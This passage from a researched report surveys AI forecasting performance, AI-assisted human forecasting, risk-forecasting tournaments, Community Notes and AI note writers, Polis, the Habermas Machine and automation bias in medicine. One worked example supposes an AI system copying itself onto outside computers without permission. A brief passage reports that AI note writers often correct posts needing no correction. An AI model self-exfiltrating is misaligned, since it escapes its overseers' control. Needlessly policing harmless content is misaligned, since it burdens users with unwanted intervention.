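| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The bots hardly improved during the first four seasons, then closed nearly the whole gap with the Pros in the fifth. In spring 2026 the Pros did better on 64% of the 99 questions, but the bots' wins were often larger. Good Judgment's statement in July that the Pros led "by a large margin" was out of date. Individual Pros still have an advantage. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. AI forecasters are also not good in general. The combined forecast of all 274 bots scored −12.1, which also shows that a crowd gains little from members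 who are much worse than its best ones.

The Metaculus Cup is open to people and bots, and on 5 September 2026 an AI system won it for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours with a couple of thousand dollars of computing power and data, and beat four companies that had together raised more than $15 million. Earlier that summer, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the professional forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) withdrew the claim he had made a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He now works with Preseen, one of the four companies.

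The Cup is weaker evidence than the team contest with the Pros, because its entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters and luck can greatly affect the results of a single season. Metaculus is running the next Cup until 1 January 2027. ForecastBench, the Cup and the team contest have different weaknesses, but all three suggest that the best AI systems are now about as good as very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months.

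### Forecasting with an AI assistant

Tools of this kind could also make ordinary people better forecasters. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant to consult. The researchers told one group's assistant to follow the habits of superforecasters, such as splitting a problem into parts and looking for errors in its own reasoning. They told a second group's assistant to be overconfident and ignore base rates. A control group had an older, weaker model that didn't give probabilities.

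Both groups with the stronger model were 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group. Surprisingly, deliberately bad advice helped about as much as good advice. Even the bad assistant may have supplied useful facts and a number to start from, or six questions may be too few to show a difference between the assistants. One question had extreme results. Without it, the group with the good assistant was 41% more accurate than the control group, and the group with the bad one was 29% more accurate. The researchers made that calculation after seeing the data, so a larger experiment is needed to test the difference.

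The researchers had also expected the assistants to help weak forecasters most and to make the group's combined forecast worse by pushing everyone towards the same answer. The data did not consistently support either prediction. The second prediction matters more for risk, because a million people who consult the same model could all make the same mistake. The experiment had only six questions, so it probably did not include one on which the model was badly wrong.

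A much smaller pilot suggests that the benefit depends on how people use the assistant. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) put 78 students and local residents in teams of three to forecast questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. People without AI averaged 0.147, the AI models alone scored 0.055, and the market scored 0.035.

Of the people who had an AI model, 24 mostly adopted its answer and scored 0.104. Nine used it to confirm what they already thought and scored 0.317, worse than if they had answered 50% every time. Another nine argued back and forth with it and scored 0.038, better than any of the models alone and close to the market's score. This last group also scored higher on questionnaires about curiosity and intellectual humility.

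These results could easily be due to chance. Ming assigned people to the three types after watching them work, so the study can't show that arguing with a model makes anyone more accurate, and good forecasters may just argue more. Ming also excluded one participant for a negative Brier score, which the formula can't produce, so the data must have contained an error. She describes the findings as preliminary and plans a larger replication. The pattern is plausible, though, because people who rely on automated advice often stop checking it, and people who only want confirmation can get it from a chatbot.

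An assistant's effect also depends on how well its user would forecast alone, and the models have improved a great deal since Schoenegger's experiment. If a model forecasts as well as a Pro, most people would do better to copy its answer than to adjust it. People can still contribute information it can't find, such as what an official said in a private meeting, and they have to decide which questions are worth asking.

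### Disagreement about catastrophes

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether argument could bring estimates of catastrophic risk closer together. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament involved 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They made forecasts alone, then worked in teams, exchanged reasons and revised their forecasts over several months. The organisers offered rewards for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy.

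The superforecasters and experts had plenty of time and good reasons to listen to each other, but they hardly changed their minds, and their forecasts stayed far apart. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%. For extinction caused by AI, the median was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts, about eight times as high.

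Superforecasters gave humanity a 99.6% chance of avoiding extinction by AI by 2100, and AI experts gave it 97%. Waiting until 2100 won't show which group judged the risk better. Both groups confidently predicted survival, so survival would barely distinguish their forecasts, and if humanity is extinct, nobody will be left to score them.

The tournament also asked about AI progress over the next few years, and both groups underestimated it. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that by 2025 an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems did so in July 2025. The superforecasters' score on that question is 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84. Both are terrible, though the experts were less wrong. The Institute later found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups across all the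 short-range questions, and no sign that people who feared extinction more answered them more or less accurately, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the Olympiad question that the experts are also right about extinction.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, based on conversations with the Institute's staff in late 2026, reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year.

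One explanation is that these misses share a cause. If AI as a whole advances faster than expected, a forecaster will be wrong about mathematics, programming and science together, so ten apparent errors can come from one misjudgement. Future forecasts could then be fairly good. The other explanation is that the usual method fails in this field. Good forecasters normally start from a base rate and adjust it slightly, but people who reasoned from a general theory, such as that larger models bring steady gains, would have done better on AI. Four years of errors in the same direction make the second explanation more likely, but they cover only one period in the history of one technology.

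AI forecasters could easily inherit this problem. Metaculus instructs its bots to give extra weight to the status quo, which would lead them to underestimate rapid change. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) warns that expecting slow change is a good rule for the next few months but may be a bad one for the next few decades. Forecasters also get little chance to correct such habits, because they may wait twenty years to learn that they were wrong. Astral Codex Ten mentions only one encouraging study of forecasts over 25 years, and that study was of human forecasters.

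### Questions that would help someone decide

An official who reads that an event has a 20% chance of happening can't tell from that whether a particular policy would make it less likely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report by the research organisation RAND, gives this as one reason why decision-makers have made little use of forecasts. It recommends *conditional* questions, which ask how likely an outcome is if something else happens first. Language models drafted most of the report, and researchers checked it.

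Conditional questions can also connect a distant danger to events that people will soon be able to observe. Between 2022 and 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 people, most of them experts, to build "conditional trees" of questions about AI risk. The aim was to find early events that would change people's minds about the final outcome. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10% chance of a disaster by 2050 and a 25% chance that an AI system will copy itself onto outside computers without permission by 2030. If the system does copy itself, she will raise her estimate for the disaster to 22%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 6%. (These estimates are consistent, because 0.25 × 22% + 0.75 × 6% = 10%.) This question is worth asking, unlike one whose answers would move her only to 11% or 9%, however easy that one is to score.

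If a sceptic agrees that the same event would also raise his estimate, learning whether it happens could reduce the disagreement between the two within a few years. But the tree shows only what they think they would conclude, and nobody can check whether 22% is the right number.

Conditional forecasts are harder to score than ordinary ones because they can be scored only if the condition is met. If a government never adopts a policy, forecasts of the policy's effects go unscored. Prediction markets then have to refund traders, which discourages operators from offering such contracts. AI systems can answer any number of conditional questions, but when the Institute tested them in about 2025, they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts whom Astral Codex Ten interviewed thought the systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters.

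Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead someone who wants to know what effect a policy would have. Suppose strict laboratory rules always halve the risk of a serious accident, and laboratories do unusually dangerous research 20% of the time. In those periods, the risk is 10% without the rules and 5% with them. In other periods, it is 1% without and 0.5% with. Governments adopt the rules in 80% of the dangerous periods and 10% of the others. An accurate forecaster will say that the chance of an accident is 3.5% if the government adopts the rules and 1.5% if it doesn't. The rules look harmful because governments mostly adopt them when the danger is already high.

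Asking about dangerous and ordinary periods separately solves this problem and shows that the rules halve the risk in both. In practice there may be many such factors and, as in a Bayesian network, their combinations soon become too many for a panel of people. An AI system could work through them. At least one company already tries something like this, though nobody has published a study of how well it works. The method would still fail if the forecaster left out an important factor, just as a fault tree fails if the analyst forgets a valve.

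Nobody can rerun history to see what would have happened without a policy. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) therefore tests forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. A forecaster reads a report on the state of the game and answers questions about its future. The researchers can then run the game from the same point with one thing changed, which gives them the correct answer to a causal question. They can also produce as many rare disasters as they need to test forecasts of them. However, a game has fixed rules and far fewer factors than a real society. A system that can't separate cause from coincidence in Freeciv probably can't do so in the real world, but success in the game would be much weaker evidence that it can.

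### Tools for strategic awareness

Forethought, the research group behind the memo on speeding up particular uses of AI, has proposed three tools that would make such analysis widely available. The first, in its *Design sketches* (2026), is "ambient superforecasting", which would work much like a search engine. A user would ask an ordinary question, such as how good British AI will be in two years. The system would turn it into several precise questions, find similar past cases and other evidence, and estimate the probabilities. It would then explain the answer and how the precise questions might differ from what the user meant.

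The second tool would explore scenarios. A user describes a situation and an action they might take, and AI models play the governments, companies and other actors involved. Another model acts as a "game master" and determines the results of their choices. After hundreds of runs, the system reports the common outcomes and the points where a small change made a large difference. The third would analyse public information about current events. For example, a reader could select a politician's statement in a news story and see what the politician might gain from it and how it fits their past behaviour.

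The forecasting tool is the most realistic. Metaculus has already released one, Autocast, which takes almost any question, according to *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*. Companies also sell similar services. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the forecasting company Mantic has worked for the British government and that hedge funds have been the quickest buyers. Forethought thinks such tools are most likely to do good if many people have them, but it expects governments and companies to be the main users, since good analysis may need a lot of computing power.

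Scenarios are much harder to test. Forethought admits that nobody can tell until 2030 whether a set of scenarios about 2030 was informative, and that any bias in the game master would affect everything that follows. Running the scenario hundreds of times doesn't remove that bias. If the game master wrongly assumes that governments always back down in a crisis, every run will end peacefully, and the user may mistake the agreement for evidence. The tool could still help planners by suggesting possibilities they had not considered, provided they ignore how often each one comes up.

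Forethought also worries that people will trust such tools too much, because language models often fail to detect when a question is unlike anything in their training data. It suggests that developers publish where their systems do well and badly, and that the tools warn users about questions on which they have a weak record. In December 2026, Metaculus's director of product demonstrated Autocast with questions that included the chance that AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100. Autocast should show such a warning beside its answer to that question, because neither it nor anyone else has a record on questions of that kind.

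## Tools that help groups check claims and reach agreement

A forecast helps a group only if its members believe it and can agree on what to do. Suppose a town's engineers estimate that an old dam has a one in ten chance of failing within twenty years. Some residents think the engineers are exaggerating to win the repair contract, so they vote against paying. Others believe the estimate but live uphill, and refuse to pay as much as people on the valley floor. A more precise estimate wouldn't solve either problem. The town needs a source that the doubters trust and a way of splitting the cost that the uphill residents accept.

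Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, addresses people's distrust of facts. Polis, an online voting tool, and the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from Google DeepMind, help people find terms they can agree on.

### How Community Notes decides what to show

Twitter, now X, started Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes on posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. If a note is rated well enough, it appears beneath the post for everyone. By June 2026, about 1.4 million people had written or rated at least one note, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025).

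With a simple majority vote, the larger political camp could decide which notes appear. X instead uses a *bridging algorithm*, a ranking method that rewards content approved by people who usually disagree. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, give its formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

A rating of 1 means "helpful" and 0 means "not helpful". The overall mean is μ, i_u is the rater's leniency, and i_n is the note's helpfulness. The rater's viewpoint is f_u and the note's viewpoint is f_n. Their product is positive if the two lean the same way and negative if they lean opposite ways.

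Raters don't state their politics. A computer looks for the values that best predict the actual ratings, and it gives similar viewpoints to people who approve of the same notes. These viewpoints closely match political ideology, with the left at one end and the right at the other, as Li and Bakker explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026). In the 2022 version, a note appeared if its helpfulness, i_n, was at least 0.40. Approval that comes from a shared viewpoint is counted in the product instead of i_n, so it doesn't help a note reach that threshold.

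Two notes can therefore have the same average rating but different outcomes. Suppose the overall mean is 0.3, no rater is unusually lenient, and viewpoints are −1 for left-leaning raters and +1 for right-leaning ones. Eight of the ten people who rate each note find it helpful.

Five people from each side rate the first note, and four on each side approve of it. The approval rate is 0.8 on both sides, so viewpoint explains none of the approval. The note's helpfulness is therefore 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and X shows the note.

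All eight left-leaning raters approve the second note, and both right-leaning raters reject it. A helpfulness of 0.2 and a viewpoint of −0.5 fit these ratings, giving predictions of 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for the left and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the right. Because the helpfulness of 0.2 is below the threshold, X doesn't show the note.

If only left-leaning people had rated the second note, and all had approved, many combinations of helpfulness and viewpoint values would fit the ratings equally well. The algorithm chooses between them by penalising large values, with a penalty five times as heavy on helpfulness as on viewpoint. It would therefore attribute most of the approval to shared politics and give the note a helpfulness of only about 0.12, so even a note that is very popular with one side needs approval from the other. The penalty also lowers the scores of the first two notes slightly,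 but not enough to change the result.

### Strong effects that come late

In an experiment on Twitter, Wojcik and colleagues randomly chose which users would see notes on posts. Those who saw a note were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the post. These figures don't measure how much less the posts spread overall, because someone who decides not to repost also keeps the post from followers who might have passed it on.

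In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) measured the overall spread of 40,078 posts from spring 2023 for which somebody had proposed a note. They compared each post that received a note with a group of posts without a visible note, weighted so that the group's combined spread matched the post's until its note appeared. After that, the post gained 46.1% fewer reposts than its comparison group.

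Over a post's whole life, however, reposts fell by only 11.6%. The two figures imply that about three quarters of the expected reposts had already happened when the note appeared. Only 16.9% of the posts received a note. If those posts were about as popular as the others, the programme cut reposts across the whole sample by roughly 2%.

*Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes two analyses by the same researchers. One found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by an average of 61%, while the other found no effect on engagement with misinformation. Studies may disagree partly because notes arrive late and most posts never get one, so notes could greatly slow the posts they are attached to and still barely change total engagement with misinformation.

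*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) calls delay a "central caveat" of Community Notes and suggests that uneven attention may be one cause. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* examined 423,915 notes written between September 2025 and March 2026. Notes that received a verdict typically waited about six hours for it, and a tenth waited nearly two days. The posts had been spreading for longer, since someone first had to see them and write the notes. X showed only 8.9% of the notes written by people. About 80% were still waiting for a verdict because too few people had rated them or because their support came from one side.

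### AI systems now write half the visible notes

In September 2025 X began letting AI writers propose notes, though people's ratings still determine which ones appear. In the R Street Institute's data, X showed 18.0% of the notes AI proposed, about twice the rate for notes by people.

AI and human writers choose different posts, so that comparison doesn't prove that AI notes are better. Li and Bakker compared notes on the same posts. Their AI writer published 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026, and X showed 13% of them, compared with 18% of the human notes. But X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. When Li and Bakker used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher for helpfulness, 0.21 against 0.18.

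The AI notes' advantage also varied with raters' politics. On the scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher.

Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that eight AI accounts were writing 50.3% of all visible Community Notes on X by May 2026, and worried that power had passed to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". However, the largest writer belongs to X itself. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by employees of X's parent company, reports that X's Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of visible ones in June 2026. The number of notes shown each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026.

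The Community Writer first estimates which posts are likely to receive a successful note. Language models research those posts and write drafts, and other models reject drafts with poor sources or little chance of approval. After publishing a note, the system checks its ratings every minute and deletes it if early ratings suggest it will fail. As a result, it produced more than half of the visible notes while using only 22% of the ratings from volunteers, whose time is what the programme lacks most.

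The most common fault of AI note writers is correcting posts that don't need correction. When raters marked an AI note as unhelpful, about half the time they said it wasn't needed. In one example from the R Street Institute's study, the note correctly gave the origin of a cartoon character, but the post it corrected was a joke.

### Agreement is not accuracy

The algorithm can accept a false note that both sides believe or reject a true one that one side dislikes. The first error seems uncommon. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, but plenty of authoritative research on those vaccines was available. With a new virus or an unfamiliar AI system, people on both sides could easily share a mistake, and the algorithm would count their agreement in the note's favour.

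The second error is common. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company NewsGuard checked 189 posts that spread false claims about the American midterm elections, and only 13 had a note. Some of the other posts may have had too few ratings, but partisan disagreement also blocks accurate notes. Renée DiResta, who has studied rumours across several elections, gives an example in Agents of Influence's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*. When the Associated Press updated its vote counts during the Los Angeles mayoral race, influencers presented the changing numbers as proof of fraud. Fact-checkers quickly explained what had happened, and people and AI systems proposed notes, but none were published.

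Requiring approval from both sides prevents more bad notes from being shown, but also blocks more good ones. Wojcik and colleagues accepted this tradeoff because they considered showing a bad note worse than missing a good one. A visible note is therefore fairly good evidence that a post is misleading, but the absence of a note is almost no evidence that the post is true.

X's rules for AI writers make the gaps worse because they give operators who want to publish more notes a reason to avoid subjects such as vaccines. The number of notes an AI system may publish depends on its success rate, which is the share of its notes that raters approve minus the share they reject. A writer with a rate of 10% may publish 50 notes a day, and one with a rate of 20% may publish 500. DiResta's own bot, which wrote about elections, needed a better record, so she had it write about health as well. Its notes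 on harmless subjects such as the causes of body odour did well, but raters were very hostile to notes explaining that COVID vaccines are safe.

Other platforms are nevertheless copying the system. Meta ended its use of professional fact-checkers in the United States in 2025 and has begun testing notes in Latin America. Its Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its decisions, said that notes were not an adequate replacement for fact-checkers, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*. The board is right, and AI writers strengthen its case because the sources they cite most often include news agencies and fact-checking organisations. They would have less to cite if platforms stopped paying for that work.

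### Polis and Taiwan

Agreement is much closer to being the goal in a dispute about what to do than in a dispute about facts. No measurement can settle, for example, how much people living uphill should pay for a dam, and a plan that everyone can accept is a success even if nobody thinks it is ideal.

Polis is software that looks for points of agreement among many people at once. An organiser asks a question, and participants write short statements such as "Every passenger should be insured". Others vote to agree, disagree or pass. Participants can't reply to each other, so arguments are unlikely to turn into quarrels. The software groups people who vote alike and highlights statements that are popular in every group.

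Suppose 900 participants belong to one group and 100 to another. In the large group, 95% support the first statement, but only 10% of the small group do, which makes 86.5% of all participants. The second statement has 75% support in each group. An ordinary poll would rank the first statement higher. Multiplying the two groups' levels of support gives about 0.1 for the first (0.95 × 0.10) and 0.56 for the second (0.75 × 0.75), which ranks the second much higher.

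Taiwan's best-known use of Polis was a 2015 consultation on how to regulate Uber, held through vTaiwan, a process run by volunteers and the government. Supporters of Uber and supporters of taxis formed separate groups, but they agreed on points such as passenger insurance and proper licences for drivers. The government drew on these points in its 2016 rules allowing taxis to operate through apps.

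The rules didn't end the conflict. Uber stopped its service in early 2017 after Taiwan raised the fines for unlicensed transport, and returned about two months later in partnership with licensed car-rental companies. Polis had helped participants find terms that many of them could accept, but it couldn't make Uber accept them. Participants in vTaiwan later discussed online alcohol sales and rules for testing new financial technology. The government didn't have to follow their conclusions, so their influence depended on which officials were interested.

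The Uber case raised ordinary questions about safety and competition. Its participants had chosen to take part, so their agreement doesn't show what the wider public wanted. Polis has had one trial closer to the risks of advanced AI. In 2023 Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans use it to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the result. But Anthropic chose the question and decided what to do with the answers.

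### The Habermas Machine

Polis shows which statements people accept, but someone still has to turn them into a proposal. The Habermas Machine writes the proposal itself. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports testing it on 5,734 people in Britain.

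The participants, usually in groups of five, each privately wrote a short opinion on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The machine used the predicted rankings as ballots in a simulated election. Its voting rule prevents nearly identical statements from splitting the vote.

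The members then ranked the leading statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The machine used the criticisms to draft new versions, and the group voted again. Across three sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They may have preferred it because they had put more work into it, so the researchers had some groups rank revisions written without the criticisms. The revisions that used the criticisms still did better.

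To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators received training and would earn a generous bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. This lead is modest, and professional mediators might have done better, since these mediators were new to the job. The machine's statements were also longer, but participants endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers controlled for length.

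Members' opinions moved closer together after they used the machine, but not when people exchanged views without a mediator. The researchers found no sign that the AI's own biases explained the change, which matters because a system that writes persuasive statements could also steer people.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, re-examines the system. The simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity, more than the model that wrote them. The system at first weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but after the criticisms it gave minority views more than their proportional weight. Whether this is a fault depends on the decision, because a small group, such as the people who live just below a dam, may have the most to lose.

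Tessler and colleagues also see a problem of trust. Anyone can inspect the rule that counts the simulated votes, and an organiser can change it to protect minorities. But it is much harder to check how a language model predicted that a particular person would dislike a sentence. Members of a small group can vote on the result themselves. If a million people took part, few could read many drafts, so the result would depend far more on the predictions. The experiments don't show whether the machine would work at that scale.

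Other critics question the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted discussion to aim at consensus, and that optimising for it may undermine deliberation. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) calls the procedure "a very controlled form of deliberation" because participants never speak to each other directly. Someone who reads a polished summary may never learn why their neighbour is afraid of the dam. However, opinions did not converge in the condition where participants exchanged views directly.

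People using these tools still have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them. This would save time, but people who had not followed the discussion might see no reason to accept the result.

The statements can also be wrong or vague, which matters particularly for technological risk. The machine selects statements for endorsement, so a group that wrongly believes a dam is sound can get a clear, fair and popular statement that it is. The machine can also produce agreement by leaving out the point in dispute. Nearly everyone would endorse "We should take safety seriously", but it wouldn't help the group decide whether to repair the dam. To decide about a dangerous technology, a group would need a reliable estimate of the risk before it started and a final statement specific enough to act on.

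Nobody appears to have used the machine for such a decision. Its published examples concern ordinary British policy, and nothing depended on the outcome. But faster deliberation is needed. Tessler and colleagues describe how American patients, doctors and advocates redesigned the formula for allocating donated kidneys. The result was widely praised, but it took 20 years.

### Prototypes and proposals

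Some organisations want many more tools of this kind. The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered researchers and builders $25,000 to $50,000 to work for twelve weeks, from July to October 2025, on AI tools that help people understand complex situations and coordinate. The foundation wanted prototypes and planned to introduce the fellows to funders at the end. Fellows could build a prototype in that time, but would have little time to test whether it improved anyone's decisions.

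Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes possible tools of this kind. One would extend community notes to everything people read. Others would highlight misleading rhetoric, trace a claim to its origin, show how reliable a speaker has been on the subject, or compare AI systems for bias and manipulation. Apart from the notes, these tools would focus on accuracy more directly than bridging does, since a politician's record of false predictions doesn't depend on whether supporters like it. But someone has to decide which predictions were false, and people who distrust that judge will distrust the record too.

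For coordination, Forethought proposes tools that quickly find a group's points of agreement, introduce people who could help each other, and negotiate for people. The tools for finding agreement would do much the same job as Polis and the Habermas Machine. Automated negotiation is more ambitious. Each party would have an AI system bargain for it, and a neutral system would use both sides' confidential information to look for a deal. In principle, this process could search through complicated bargains in minutes.

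Suppose two governments are discussing how long to delay a dangerous technology. One would accept up to ten months, and the other insists on at least six. If they hide these limits from each other, they may never discover that a deal is possible. A neutral system given both limits can propose eight months without revealing either one.

Secrecy doesn't remove the temptation to lie. If the system always splits the difference, the first government can claim that it would accept at most seven months and bring the delay down to six and a half. If the second also exaggerates and demands nine, the system finds no overlap and the talks fail, although a deal was possible. Even if both governments were honest, they would need some way to verify that each was keeping the deal.

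Forethought suggests automated negotiation as an idea to develop but reports no trial of it. A first test would be cheap. Researchers could give pairs of people secret limits on the terms they could accept, and pay each person according to the result. Some pairs would negotiate by themselves and others through an AI system. Because the researchers set the limits, they would know which deals were possible and could count how many of them each method found. They could also count how often people lied to the AI system.

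## What happens to people's judgement when they rely on a tool

People still have to decide whether to accept a deal proposed by an AI negotiator, or whether to act on a forecast, an alarm or a risk model. The quality of the final decision depends on the tool's accuracy and on whether its user knows when to follow or overrule it. Most of the evidence comes from medicine and from online studies with paid volunteers, where researchers know the right answers and can count the mistakes.

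### Better than both, in between, or worse than either

Suppose an inspector and a computer each judge whether 100 bridges are safe. The inspector judges 70 correctly and the computer 80. Both are right on 60 bridges, only the inspector on 10, only the computer on 20, and neither on the last 10. An inspector who always knew which judgement to trust would get 90 right, more than either alone. One who settled disagreements by tossing a coin would get about 75, and one who always settled them wrongly would get 60.

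The computer offers this inspector 20 useful corrections. If the inspector rejects 2 of them, they have to catch more than 2 of the computer's errors to do better than the computer alone. That gets harder as the computer improves. If it were right about 95 bridges, the inspector might be able to correct it on only 2, so wrongly rejecting 3 of its corrections would outweigh the benefit of catching those 2 errors.

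*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Because the tasks were very different, the paper uses Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much scores vary), with a correction for small samples.

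On average, people with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). An organisation that cared only about the measured results would therefore have done better, on average, using only the more accurate one.

The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse (−0.54). One team found both patterns in experiments that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest this may be because people who are good at a task are also better at telling when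 the AI is wrong, but they did not test this.

The type of task mattered too. The combination lost accuracy when people chose among fixed options (−0.27) and may have gained when they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image (0.19, though this could be due to chance). Deciding whether an alarm is real is the first kind of task, and drafting an emergency plan is the second.

Nearly all of those experiments predate the wide use of chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI (systems that produce text or images) and found much the same. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (−0.35). AI agents searched for the papers, selected them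 and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data are probably wrong. But the new papers hardly overlap with the old ones, and random errors would be unlikely to reproduce the earlier result so closely.

Trials with doctors show that people can fail to get the full benefit of a good tool. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those who could consult a large language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those who could not, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a later trial in which the AI gave either the first opinion or the second. Both arrangements improved diagnoses, but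 the doctors still did not clearly beat the AI alone, according to *AI Consilium* (2026).

Some users trust the tool too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, about an experiment with 227 radiologists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them by one standard measure, but its advice did not improve their accuracy on average. His team concluded that the radiologists had given the advice too little weight.

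### Following a tool that is wrong

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows that the advice is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

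Experience protected people more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans, with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked something harmless. Without the AI, inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings, but with the false marks they did so in only 7. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. Each group had only three readers, though, and Dratsch's results suggest that experts are susceptible too.

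A wrong suggestion can also change what people look at. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment that tracked radiologists' eyes. When the AI wrongly gave the all-clear, the share of cancers that the typical radiologist found fell from 71% to 39%, and radiologists looked at the cancers less often and for less time. This is worse than weighing the evidence badly, because someone who never looks at the evidence has no basis for overruling the AI.

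People may follow a machine's wrong advice even when they have read the evidence correctly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists saw wrong AI estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they had classified the image correctly, they changed the patient's treatment plan to fit the wrong estimate. A researcher who recorded only how they classified the images would have missed these changes.

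The harm from automation bias depends on how often the tool is wrong and how often people follow it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports 560 assessments by pathologists with AI support. They switched to the AI's side of a threshold 67 times, 29 times for the better and 38 for the worse. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Pathologists became less accurate in 32 readings and improved in more than that, and the researchers attributed 12 of the 32 losses to pathologists adopting the AI's error.

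That is reassuring for lung pathology, where most cases will resemble ones the AI has already processed. It is less reassuring for rare disasters, because people who use a tool that has been right thousands of times have little reason to check the unfamiliar case on which it fails. General distrust would not solve this either. Petrov was right to doubt the Soviet satellite warning in 1983, but an officer who doubted every warning would also have dismissed a real one.

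### Losing the skill

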